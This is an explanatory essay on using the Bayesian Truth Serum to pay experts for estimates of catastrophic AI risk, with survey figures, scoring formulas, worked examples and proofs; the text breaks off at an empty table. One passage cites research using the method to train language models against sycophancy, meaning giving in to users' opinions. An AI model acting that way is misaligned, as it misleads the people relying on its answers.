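# Using the Bayesian Truth Serum to elicit expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk

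## Why expert estimates of AI catastrophe are hard to reward

The Bayesian Truth Serum is a way to pay people for survey answers that nobody can check. Drazen Prelec introduced it in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent answers a question, predicts how the others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed using the method to get experts' estimates of the risk of AI disasters. The government would use these estimates to set the fees that AI developers would pay for public insurance against such disasters.

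Experts already give many numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, which a fee could be based on. Almost nobody pays them according to how good these estimates are, and the standard way of doing so does not work for this risk.

### What experts now answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant; in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The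 institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers without either assumption, and the combined forecast of four leading AI models from September 2026.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
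| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert estimates a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the risk these experts see.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The final version was published two years later. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to that version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A fee based on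 the mean would be about three times a fee based on the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists the results of a 2024 round as still to come, so the 2023 figures remain in use.

Most discussions still cite an older set of estimates, from a tournament on threats to human survival that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. For questions about the distant future, the institute rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. The difference between that 12% and the 5% of 2026 does not show that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited the 2022 and 2026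 experts separately.

Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. These figures are much higher than the estimate of 0.3% by 2030, but they are based on a far lower threshold of harm.

An expert's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly that person believes it will happen, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Such an estimate can still have an exact meaning: someone who holds it would be indifferent between a prize if the catastrophe happens and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls in 100. It is less clear whether experts mean anything this definite. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*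 (Axios, 2026) suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

### Dishonesty, carelessness, conformity and error

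Some respondents may not say what they believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces an account by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He says that executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to sound sensible, but voice fear in private. This is one person's testimony, and it concerns interviews rather than surveys, but a respondent who suspects that an employer or colleague might see the form faces the same pressure. Respondents can also have reasons to overstate the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who wants that, and who expects regulators to read the results, has a reason to round 5%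 up to 10%. Harford retells the story of an astrologer who saved his own life with a forecast that had nothing to do with the stars. Louis XI of France meant to execute him and asked him to foretell the hour of his own death, and the astrologer answered that it would come three days before the king's.

Experts with no motive to mislead may still answer carelessly. Forming a considered probability takes effort, and Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that respondents whose pay does not depend on their answers have no financial reason to make that effort. AI Impacts pays people for taking part, in order to raise the response rate (its FAQ mentions sending $50 to about 2,000 people), but a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. Only 10.3% of its respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines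 smarter than humans. Those who had thought about the matter little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result by being more likely to respond. But the medians would look much the same if 5% were simply the figure people write down when they have not thought about the question.

An expert's estimate may also be a figure they have heard. AI Impacts says its first survey was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the median for the worst outcomes has been at least 5% in every round. A respondent who writes 5% because it seems respectable adds nothing to the sample, and the person running the survey cannot tell that answer from one reached independently. Paying respondents can easily make conformity worse. Lehmann describes a game that pays two players when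 they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the partner will, does better to write "lynx", so the game does not record the player's more specific knowledge.

Experts can also give honest answers that are wrong. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and by a little. These results show that sincere, well-informed people can err in the same direction. They don't show that the catastrophe estimates are too low, because the forecasts were about what AI would be able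 to do, not how many people it might kill.

Payment can reduce dishonesty, carelessness and conformity because people choose these behaviors, and money can change their choices. It is unlikely to correct a respondent who is sincere, careful and independent but still wrong. Payment might persuade that person to read for another hour, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has. It may also fail to prevent dishonesty when respondents care what happens to their answers, as an adviser with political views might. Lehmann sets this case aside because it calls for different mechanisms. A researcher who wants a moratorium may care more about getting one than about a survey payment of a few hundred dollars.

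### Paying for accuracy when the outcome will be known

Proper scoring rules work well for ordinary forecasts. They base pay on the actual outcome, and respondents maximise their expected pay by stating their true probability. In the logarithmic version, pay depends on the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that the respondent gave to whatever happened. Suppose a surveyor pays $200 plus $50 times that logarithm. A respondent who was certain and right receives the full $200, because ln 1 is zero. For any probability below 1, the logarithm is negative, so the respondent receives less, and the amount falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

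Suppose a surveyor asks in January whether a cyberattack carried out by AI will cause more than $1 billion in damage before the end of the year, and a respondent privately thinks the chance is 20%.

| Reported probability | Pay if the attack happens | Pay if it does not | Expected pay, given a belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $165.34 | $165.34 | $165.34 |
| 20% | $119.53 | $188.84 | $174.98 |
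| 5% | $50.21 | $197.44 | $167.99 |
| 0% | unlimited loss | $200.00 | unlimited loss |

Reporting a true belief maximizes expected pay, whatever that belief is. For a true belief p and a report q, expected pay is 200 + 50 × [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]. Its slope with respect to q is 50 × [p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)], which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p, so reporting a number higher or lower than p reduces expected pay.

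The rule also rewards effort. Suppose an afternoon's research has a one-in-five chance of moving the respondent's estimate to 80% and a four-in-five chance of moving it to 5%. Calculated beforehand, expected pay is $187.06 with the research and $174.98 without it, a gain of about $12. Respondents gain nothing by conforming, because other people's answers do not affect their pay. Economists call honesty a dominant strategy here because it is the best choice whatever anybody else does. As Lehmann notes, this holds strictly only for respondents who care about their average winnings and not about the risk.

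### Paying after a catastrophe

When the same rule is applied to an AI catastrophe by 2100, the delay before payment greatly weakens the incentive to answer honestly. At an interest rate of 3%, again an invented figure, a dollar due at the end of 2100 is worth about 11 cents at the end of 2026, so the $6.99 that the respondent in the table loses by saying 5% instead of 20% shrinks to 78 cents. Many of today's experts will not be alive to collect their payments. The honest answer is still the best one, however, because discounting multiplies all the payments by the same constant. Lehmann observes that, for the same reason, a scoring rule still works if the surveyor has only a small chance of ever checking the answer.

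That reasoning holds only if payment is equally likely whatever happens, but a catastrophe could prevent payment. The surveyor or the respondent may be dead, or money may be worthless. Harford notes that forecasters' usual method of setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die. In Lehmann's commercial example, a boss asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt before the quarter ends. If the firm will pay the employee only after the quarter ends, the employee should answer zero, because a bankrupt firm would not pay.

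Somebody who is paid only if the world survives can ignore the table's column for the case in which the event happens. In the remaining column, the pay is $165.34 for reporting 50%, $188.84 for 20%, $197.44 for 5% and $200 for zero, so that person does best to report zero, whatever they believe. A rule designed to elicit honest probabilities would therefore collect zeros even from people who are privately alarmed.

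A catastrophe as the institute defines it could leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive, so a well-organised surveyor might still be able to pay respondents afterwards. But respondents would still have an incentive to underreport the risk if money would be worth less to them after a catastrophe. If a respondent values a dollar after a catastrophe at a tenth of a dollar without one, the best report for a true belief of 20% is 2.4%.

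Paying in advance would replace the incentive to report a risk near zero with an incentive to overstate it. The surveyor could supply the missing payment for catastrophe by making it today, then settle the difference in 2100 if no catastrophe has occurred. But respondents would get money immediately for reporting a high probability, and any penalty for overstating it would come only at the settlement. A respondent who values a dollar at the settlement at 50 cents today, and believes the probability of catastrophe is 20%, does best to report 60%. The surveyor would also have to collect any money owed in 2100, probably from the respondents' heirs.

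A more practical option is to score people on smaller disasters, which happen soon enough and leave everyone able to pay. Harford sees some promise in this, since we might learn something about large losses from small ones. The institute already asks about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives it 62% by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters are therefore more worried than experts about accidents of this size, though in 2022 they were much less worried than experts about catastrophe. The link between small disasters and large ones is also disputed. Some of the institute's forecasters expect early disasters to bring in protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity, and a good record on the small question can't show whether they are right.

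### Using other people's answers instead

Estimates that can't be scored against the outcome might instead be scored against other respondents' answers. Prelec's method does this, as do the rest of the more than 25 mechanisms that Lehmann reviews. This approach avoids the lynx problem only because what a person has seen changes what that person should expect others to have seen.

Suppose that today's methods of controlling AI will either work or fail on much more capable systems, and that every expert initially gives failure a 20% chance. Each expert then runs one test. 60% of experts will get an alarming result if the methods are going to fail, and 20% will if the methods are going to work. Each expert's result is their private signal, meaning evidence or an impression that other respondents may lack.

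Bayesian updating revises the probability of each possibility according to how likely it made the evidence. An alarming result can occur because the methods will fail and the test shows it (20% × 60% = 12%), or because the methods will hold and the test misleads (80% × 20% = 16%). The first case accounts for 12 of the 28 percentage points, so an expert who sees an alarming result now puts the chance of failure at 43%. By the same arithmetic, an expert who sees a reassuring result lowers it to 11%.

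The two experts also differ in what they expect of their colleagues. The alarmed one expects 37% of the others to have had an alarming result (43% of 60%, plus 57% of 20%), while the reassured one expects 24%. Each expert's evidence affects their guess about the others, and a payment rule can use that effect without anybody learning whether the methods hold.

The example relied on a common prior. All the experts started from 20% and agreed on how much a test reveals, so they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. Real experts may not share a prior. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group of participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%.

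Paying people by comparison with each other also changes what a designer can guarantee about honesty. Under a proper scoring rule a respondent can ignore everyone else, but here the best answer depends on what the others do. The most a designer can usually offer is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. In a truth-telling equilibrium, honesty is each respondent's best choice provided the others are honest. But the same scheme may also have dishonest equilibria, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right once everybody does it. Respondents who talk to one another can look for these, and Lehmann warns that they can collude to manipulate their rewards.

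## How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores an answer

In the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents choose from a fixed list of answers, so a surveyor who wants a probability has to offer ranges. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, gives the example of a question about global warming by 2100 with four ranges, from below 2°C to above 8°C. The surveyor then works through six steps:

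1. Ask each respondent to choose one answer.
2. Ask the prediction question: what share of respondents will choose each answer? Each person's predictions must add up to 100%.
3. When everyone has replied, calculate the actual share that chose each answer.
4. For each answer, take the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
5. Calculate two scores for each respondent: an information score for the answer and a prediction score for the predictions.
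6. Add the two scores together.

Nobody can learn their score until the survey closes, and the surveyor has to keep all the answers secret until then.

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If two respondents predict 2% and 32%, the geometric mean is 8%, while the ordinary average is 17%. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and one very low prediction can lower it a lot.

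### The formula

A respondent who chose answer j receives this score:

ln(xⱼ / gⱼ) + α × Σₖ [xₖ × ln(yₖ / xₖ)]

Here x is the actual share of respondents who chose an answer, g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer, and y is this respondent's own prediction for it. The subscript j marks the answer the respondent chose, and k stands for each answer on the list in turn. Σₖ means that the surveyor calculates the bracket for every answer and adds up the results. The surveyor chooses α (alpha) in advance to set how much the predictions count.

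The first part of the formula is the information score. It is positive if the respondent's answer was surprisingly common, meaning that more people chose it than the group predicted, and negative if fewer did. The sum in the second part is the prediction score, which penalizes inaccurate predictions. It is zero for a respondent who predicted every share exactly and negative for everyone else.

### A worked example

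Suppose that 100 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 40% | 50% | −0.22 |
| 1% to 10% | 40% | 38% | +0.05 |
| Above 10% | 20% | 8% | +0.92 |

The information score for "above 10%" is ln(20/8), or about 0.92. Everyone who chose that answer gets the same information score, whatever they predicted. The least popular answer scores highest here because it was 2.5 times as common as the group predicted.

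The score of +0.92 shows that more experts put the risk above 10% than the group expected. It does not show that they are right, since they could all have read the same mistaken paper. Prelec proves that if everybody is honest and the sample is unlimited, the scores rank respondents by how much probability they give to the correct answer. But the proof requires the distribution of answers to contain enough information to establish which answer is correct, and no set of expert opinions is likely to settle whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train language models not to give in to users' opinions. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, they caution that if a model's own beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the error.

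An answer can be surprisingly common without being more common than the ordinary average of the predictions. If half the group predicted 2% for an answer and half predicted 32%, the geometric mean would be 8%, and an actual share of 20% would again earn +0.92. The same share would earn only +0.16 if measured against the ordinary average of 17%. Anyone who reads a high information score as a sign of a hidden opinion should therefore check how widely the predictions were spread.

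The geometric means in the table add up to 96%. The total is always below 100% when respondents make different predictions, and the surveyor should not scale the means up to total 100%. Doing so here would lower every information score by 0.04, and the group's scores would no longer add up to zero when α = 1.

Now take one respondent who predicted 45% for "below 1%", 40% for "1% to 10%" and 15% for "above 10%".

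| Answer | Actual share | This respondent's prediction | Actual share × ln(prediction / actual share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 40% | 45% | +0.047 |
| 1% to 10% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Above 10% | 20% | 15% | −0.058 |
| Prediction score | | | −0.010 |

With α = 1, this respondent's total is +0.91 if they answered "above 10%", +0.04 if they answered "1% to 10%" and −0.23 if they answered "below 1%". The surveyor still has to convert these points into money.

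A respondent who predicted 70%, 25% and 5% would have a prediction score of −0.24. Most of that loss comes from the last answer, where the prediction was a quarter of the actual share. The logarithm depends on ratios, so predicting 5% for an answer that 20% of people choose lowers the score far more than predicting 65% for one that 80% choose.

### What α does

A higher α gives predictions more weight relative to the choice of answer. In the example, the two respondents' prediction scores differ by 0.23, while the highest and lowest information scores differ by 1.14, so the choice of answer matters much more than the quality of the predictions when α = 1. Raising α to 5 would increase the difference from predictions to 1.15 points, about the same as the difference between the highest and lowest information scores.

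In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues note that honesty is an equilibrium for any α above zero, given Prelec's assumptions. They chose α = 1 for their surveys, as most users of the method do. At that value the game is zero-sum, meaning that all respondents' scores add up to zero, whatever they answer and predict. A surveyor who pays each of 100 people $100 plus $50 per point therefore knows in advance that the total will be $10,000.

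Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues explain in *Game of Duels* why the scores cancel out. They show that the whole formula is equivalent to a series of payments between pairs of respondents. Each respondent pays every other respondent

(1/n) × ln(actual share of the recipient's answer / the payer's prediction for that answer)

where n is the number of respondents. If the payer predicted too high a share, the logarithm is negative and the points go the other way.

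Suppose the respondent who predicted 45%, 40% and 15% exchanges points with the other experts. This respondent expected 15% to answer "above 10%" and 20% did, so the respondent gives each of those 20 people 0.0029 points. The respondent overestimated "below 1%" and receives 0.0012 points from each of the 40 people who chose it. The prediction for the middle answer was exact, so no points are exchanged for it. In total the respondent gives 0.058 points and receives 0.047, a net loss of 0.010, which is the prediction score. The information score is what the respondent receives from everybody for their own answer. Every point one person gains is lost by another, so the total across all respondents is always zero.

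For any other α, the average score is (1 − α) times the average information score. In the example, the average information score is 0.115 (40% of −0.22, plus 40% of 0.05, plus 20% of 0.92), so the average respondent would gain 0.06 points with α = 0.5 and lose 0.11 with α = 2.

There is another reason to choose α = 1 in a small survey. Each respondent's own answer counts toward the actual shares, and their prediction counts toward the geometric mean. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that these two effects on the best prediction cancel only when α = 1. Suppose one of 20 respondents expects 20% of the others to share their answer. By the same proof, this person's best prediction is 22% if α = 2 and 15.6% if α = 0.5. With 1,000 respondents and α = 2, the best prediction is 20.04%, so the distortion hardly matters in a large survey.

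Papers differ in where they place α, which matters when comparing them. Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) multiplies the information score by α, so a value of 2 there gives extra weight to the answer rather than to the predictions, as it does in the formula above.

### The version for a limited number of respondents

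Prelec designed the formula above for an unlimited population. He also published a version for real samples, which keeps respondents from influencing the figures used to score them. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) describes this version for questions with two answers, and it works the same way with three. To compare a respondent with each of the others, the surveyor leaves out both people, recalculates the actual shares and geometric means from everybody else, and computes the two scores. The respondent's final score is the sum of the scores from all the comparisons. With 100 respondents there are 99 comparisons, so dividing the sum by 99 puts it on the same scale as the original formula.

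The surveyor also adds one imaginary answer to each category. Without these, if only one respondent chose an answer, its actual share would be zero once the surveyor left that respondent out, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

In the survey of 100 experts, comparing someone who answered "above 10%" with someone who answered "below 1%" leaves 98 other people, of whom 39 chose "below 1%", 40 chose "1% to 10%" and 19 chose "above 10%". Adding the three imaginary answers brings the counts to 40, 41 and 20 out of 101. The share for "above 10%" is then 19.8%, almost the same as the original 20%.

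The imaginary answers matter much more when a category is nearly empty. Suppose a survey has 50 respondents and only one of the 48 people left in a comparison chose "above 10%". That share is 2.1%, but the imaginary answers raise it to 2 out of 51, or 3.9%, which adds 0.63 to the information score of anyone who gives that answer. Surveys about AI catastrophe are likely to have nearly empty categories at the extremes.

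In very small groups, the distortion can make a false answer score higher than an honest one. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three respondents who each have either a "high" or a "low" impression. Someone with a high impression believes each of the others has a 76% chance of sharing it. If the others are honest, this person can expect to score −0.45 for an honest answer and +0.30 for a false one. This happens because each comparison includes only one real answer, and the two imaginary ones make the less common answer look more popular than it is. With the same beliefs and an unlimited number of respondents, the expected scores are +0.19 for the honest answer and −0.24 for the false one. Prelec's guarantee of honesty holds once the sample is large enough, but the size needed depends on the respondents' prior beliefs, which the surveyor does not know.

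The limited-sample version can also affect the budget. The formula that Witkowski and Parkes give is not zero-sum when α = 1, although Mytsyk and colleagues describe the limited-sample version that way. If three respondents all answer "yes" and all predict 80% for "yes", each scores −0.46, for a total of −1.39. A surveyor who needs a fixed budget could use the original formula with α = 1, as Mytsyk and colleagues do with groups of 64 responses. For a panel of several hundred experts, the two versions give similar scores except for answers that only a few people choose.

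### Predictions of zero

Respondents who think an answer very unlikely will often predict that 0% of people will choose it, especially if the form accepts only whole percentages. If even one person does choose it, the prediction score includes the logarithm of zero, and the respondent's score is minus infinity. The geometric mean of the predictions for that answer also falls to zero, because a single zero makes their product zero. Everyone who chose the answer then has a score of plus infinity, so one prediction of 0% can make the payment scheme unworkable.

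The imaginary answers do not solve this problem, because they keep the actual shares above zero but leave the predictions unchanged. Witkowski and Parkes point out that a prediction of 0% or 100% still makes the score unboundedly negative. Because of the imaginary answers, predicting 0% for an answer has this effect even when no real respondent chooses it.

The surveyor can prevent infinite scores by setting a floor on predictions. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, replace each predicted share y with

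(1 − ε) × y + ε / M

where M is the number of possible answers and ε (epsilon) is a small number that the surveyor chooses. With three answers and ε = 0.03, a prediction of 0% becomes 1%, while 45% becomes 44.65%. The adjusted predictions still add up to 100%. Carvalho and Larson prove that, with α = 1, every score then lies between −2 ln(M/ε) and ln(M/ε), which here means between −9.2 and +4.6.

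They adjust the actual shares in the same way, so a respondent who predicts every share exactly still has a prediction score of zero. In the worked example, someone who predicted 55%, 45% and 0% would now have a prediction score of −0.45. This is much lower than the −0.01 for the respondent who predicted 45%, 40% and 15%, but it is finite, so the surveyor can work out the payment.

A simpler floor raises any prediction below 1% to 1% and leaves the actual shares unchanged. It also prevents infinite scores, but it gives respondents no incentive to be accurate below 1%. A respondent who expects 0.5% of people to choose an answer would lose nothing by predicting 0%. Under Carvalho and Larson's adjustment, 0.5% remains that respondent's best prediction.

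## Why honest and careful answers should earn more

The truth serum rewards honesty only if people expect their own true opinion to be surprisingly common. Prelec argues that they should expect this because a person's own opinion is a sample of one. An expert who thinks an AI catastrophe likely knows of at least one informed person who thinks so, and can guess that whatever was persuasive has persuaded others too. Experts who think it unlikely lack that evidence, so they predict a smaller share of worried colleagues. The group's predictions come from both kinds of expert, so the worried expert expects them to be too low.

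Experts can expect an honest answer to score best even if they think they are in the minority. A worried expert might expect 30% of colleagues to agree but the group to predict only 20%, and that difference is enough to favor the honest answer. An unworried expert likewise expects the group to underestimate the number of unworried people. The two cannot both be right about the group, but each can expect to do best by giving their real opinion.

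### The coin

Prelec's example is a coin that is either fair or always lands heads. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and each of a very large number of respondents privately sees one toss and reports it.

A respondent who sees tails knows that the coin is fair, and so predicts that 50% of the others saw heads. A respondent who sees heads thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance that it is fair, and so predicts 83% heads (two-thirds of 100% plus one-third of 50%).

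If the coin is fair, half the respondents make each prediction. The geometric mean of their predictions is 65% for heads and 29% for tails, and the actual shares are 50% each. If the coin always lands heads, everyone predicts 83% heads and the actual share is 100%.

| The coin | Information score for "heads" | Information score for "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.26 | +0.55 |
| Always heads | +0.18 | unlimited loss |

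Only the top row applies to someone who saw tails, who earns 0.55 by telling the truth and loses 0.26 by lying. Someone who saw heads and reports it honestly has a two-thirds chance of scoring +0.18 and a one-third chance of scoring −0.26, for an expected score of +0.04. If they lied, they would have a two-thirds chance of being the only person to report tails, which would bring an unlimited loss.

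### Strong or weak evidence about AI

The same reasoning works when no signal is conclusive. In this invented example, experts hold either a high or a low estimate of the risk, and the evidence for the risk is equally likely to be strong or weak. 60% of experts hold a high estimate if the evidence is strong, and 20% do if it is weak.

An expert with a high estimate puts the chance of strong evidence at 75%, because high estimates are three times as common when the evidence is strong as when it is weak. This expert predicts that 50% of colleagues hold a high estimate (75% of 60%, plus 25% of 20%). An expert with a low estimate puts the chance of strong evidence at one in three and predicts that 33% of colleagues hold a high one. With a very large number of honest respondents, the results are as follows.

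| Evidence | Actual share with a high estimate | Geometric mean of predictions | Score for "high" | Score for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 42.5% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Weak | 20% | 36.1% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

Experts do not know which row applies, so they weight each row by how likely they think it is. For an expert with a high estimate, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11.

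| Expert's real estimate | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for lying |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Low | +0.05 | −0.28 |

At $50 a point, lying costs the first expert about $15 and the second about $16.

These are averages, and an honest expert can still score lower than a dishonest one. If the evidence turns out to be strong, an expert with a low estimate scores −0.34 by answering honestly and would have scored +0.34 by lying. Mytsyk and colleagues describe a more extreme case, with two possible answers and respondents who all predict about 50% for each. If 90% of them favour the first answer, someone who always gives that answer scores 0.59, while honest people average 0.37. On another question, where only 10% favour the first answer, the person who always gives it scores −1.61. Honest people score higher on average over many questions, but a survey about AI catastrophe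 may ask only one, so the incentive works only if respondents care about their expected score.

### What Prelec proved

Prelec's theorem depends on these conditions:

- Respondents have a common prior, and each knows that the others have it. The surveyor does not need to know what it is.
- Once the true distribution of opinions is fixed, each person's private signal is an independent draw from it.
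- The question is impersonally informative, meaning that two respondents give the same answer if and only if they hold the same beliefs about how others answer.
- The number of respondents is unlimited, so nobody can affect the figures used to score them.
- Respondents want the highest expected score and care about nothing else.

Under these conditions, giving an honest answer and an honest prediction is an equilibrium for any α above zero.

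Prelec also shows that the truth-telling equilibrium gives the highest expected information score of any equilibrium, and that this score is never negative.

The last part of the theorem applies when α = 1. An honest respondent's total score is then the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. If the coin is fair, for example, the people who saw tails score +0.55 for their answer and zero for their prediction, which was exactly right. Those who saw heads score −0.26 for their answer and −0.29 for their prediction, or −0.55 in total. The difference is 1.10, the logarithm of 3, because the first group was certain that the coin was fair and the second gave that a probability of one third.

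In *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) asked whether a different payment scheme could rank people differently. They considered schemes in which an honest respondent's pay depends on the probabilities that respondents gave to the true distribution. They proved that any such scheme that makes honesty the best choice for every possible prior must rank respondents in the same order as the truth serum does. Under further conditions on how smoothly pay varies, the scheme must also use logarithms.

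### The proof

Let w stand for the true distribution of opinions, t for the respondent's own signal, s for a colleague's signal and a for the respondent's answer. P(w | t) is the probability that someone who has seen t assigns to w. We assume everyone else answers honestly.

**Write down the expected score.** If the true distribution is w, the share of people giving answer a is P(a | w). A colleague with signal s predicts P(a | s) for that share. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the expected information score is

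Σ_w P(w | t) × Σ_s P(s | w) × ln [P(a | w) / P(a | s)]

Signals are conditionally independent given w, so for someone who knows w, the respondent's signal gives no further information about a colleague's. The product P(w | t) × P(s | w) is therefore the probability of both w and s given t, which also equals P(s | t) × P(w | s, t). For the same reason, P(a | w) equals P(a | w, s).

**Apply Bayes' rule.** The ratio P(a | w, s) / P(a | s) shows how much more likely answer a becomes when w is true. By Bayes' rule it equals P(w | s, a) / P(w | s), which shows how much more likely w becomes after someone gives answer a. The expected score is now

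Σ_s P(s | t) × Σ_w P(w | s, t) × ln [P(w | s, a) / P(w | s)]

The respondent can influence only P(w | s, a), which is what a colleague would believe after hearing the answer and taking it as honest. The weights P(w | s, t) are what the two would believe if they shared their real signals. By Gibbs' inequality, an average of logarithms with fixed weights is highest when the distribution inside the logarithm equals the weights. The two are equal when the respondent answers t. Any other answer lowers the expected score unless it would leave every colleague with the same beliefs as t would, and the impersonally informative condition rules that out.

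So the truth serum applies an ordinary proper scoring rule to the forecast of an imagined colleague. The more the respondent's answer improves the colleague's forecast of w, the more the respondent earns, and a false answer would mislead the colleague.

Suppose an expert in the AI example has a high estimate. A colleague with a low estimate believes there is a 33% chance that the evidence is strong. An honest answer from the expert would raise this to 60%, which is what the two of them should believe after sharing their signals, and a lie would lower it to 20%. A colleague with a high estimate would go from 75% to 90% after an honest answer and to 60% after a lie. The expert expects half of all colleagues to have low estimates and half to have high ones. Honesty improves the forecasts of colleagues with low estimates by 0.15 points and those of colleagues with high estimates by 0.07, which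 gives the average of 0.11 in the table. Lying worsens them by 0.23 and 0.15, which gives the average of −0.19.

The same inequality applies to the predictions. The prediction score uses a logarithmic scoring rule, so a respondent who expects a share P(k | t) of people to choose answer k gets the highest expected score by predicting P(k | t). This is the best prediction whichever answer the respondent gives, so nobody can gain by adjusting the answer and the prediction together.

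### Groups that agree on a false answer

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* gives a simpler proof that the truth-telling equilibrium has the highest information score. For somebody who already has one signal, the average expected score equals the mutual information between one person's answer and the overall distribution of answers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If respondents exaggerate, guess or round their answers to a respectable figure, each answer reveals less about what the rest of the group has seen, and the average score falls. Mytsyk and colleagues show that if everybody gives the same answer regardless of their signal, the expected information score is zero.

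However, experts lose nothing if they all swap the labels, with those who have high estimates answering "low" and those who have low estimates answering "high". Their answers are then as informative as honest ones. A proof in the same framework shows that no payment scheme can rule this out unless its designer knows the prior. The swap takes as much work as answering honestly and needs precise coordination, so it is not a serious worry for a survey of experts.

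Experts agreeing to give identical answers is a bigger concern, because honest groups earn no more than colluding ones in the zero-sum version, where α = 1. In the AI example, honest experts average +0.07 for their answers and −0.07 for their predictions, which cancel out. An honest group earns more in total only if the surveyor sets α below 1. With α = 0.5, the average total would be about 0.04 points, or $1.81 at $50 a point. That gives experts little reason to refuse to collude, and the surveyor would have to give up the fixed budget to offer it.

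### "Is this our final century?"

In his 2004 paper, Prelec applied the method to the question "Is this our final century?", which is much like the one about AI catastrophe. In his model, experts share a prior and privately receive signals about how credible the threat is. He calculated expected scores for experts whose true estimates were 90% and 50%, using priors of 50% and 20%. Reporting the true estimate always scored best, so an expert had no reason to move it toward the shared prior.

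A proper scoring rule would also favour the true estimate, but the truth serum can pay as soon as the survey closes.

A smaller invented example shows how the incentive varies with the size of the lie. Experts can give a low, medium or high estimate. If the evidence is strong, 20% give a low estimate, 30% a medium one and 50% a high one. If it is weak, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Strong and weak evidence are equally likely.

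| Real estimate | Expected score for "low" | For "medium" | For "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
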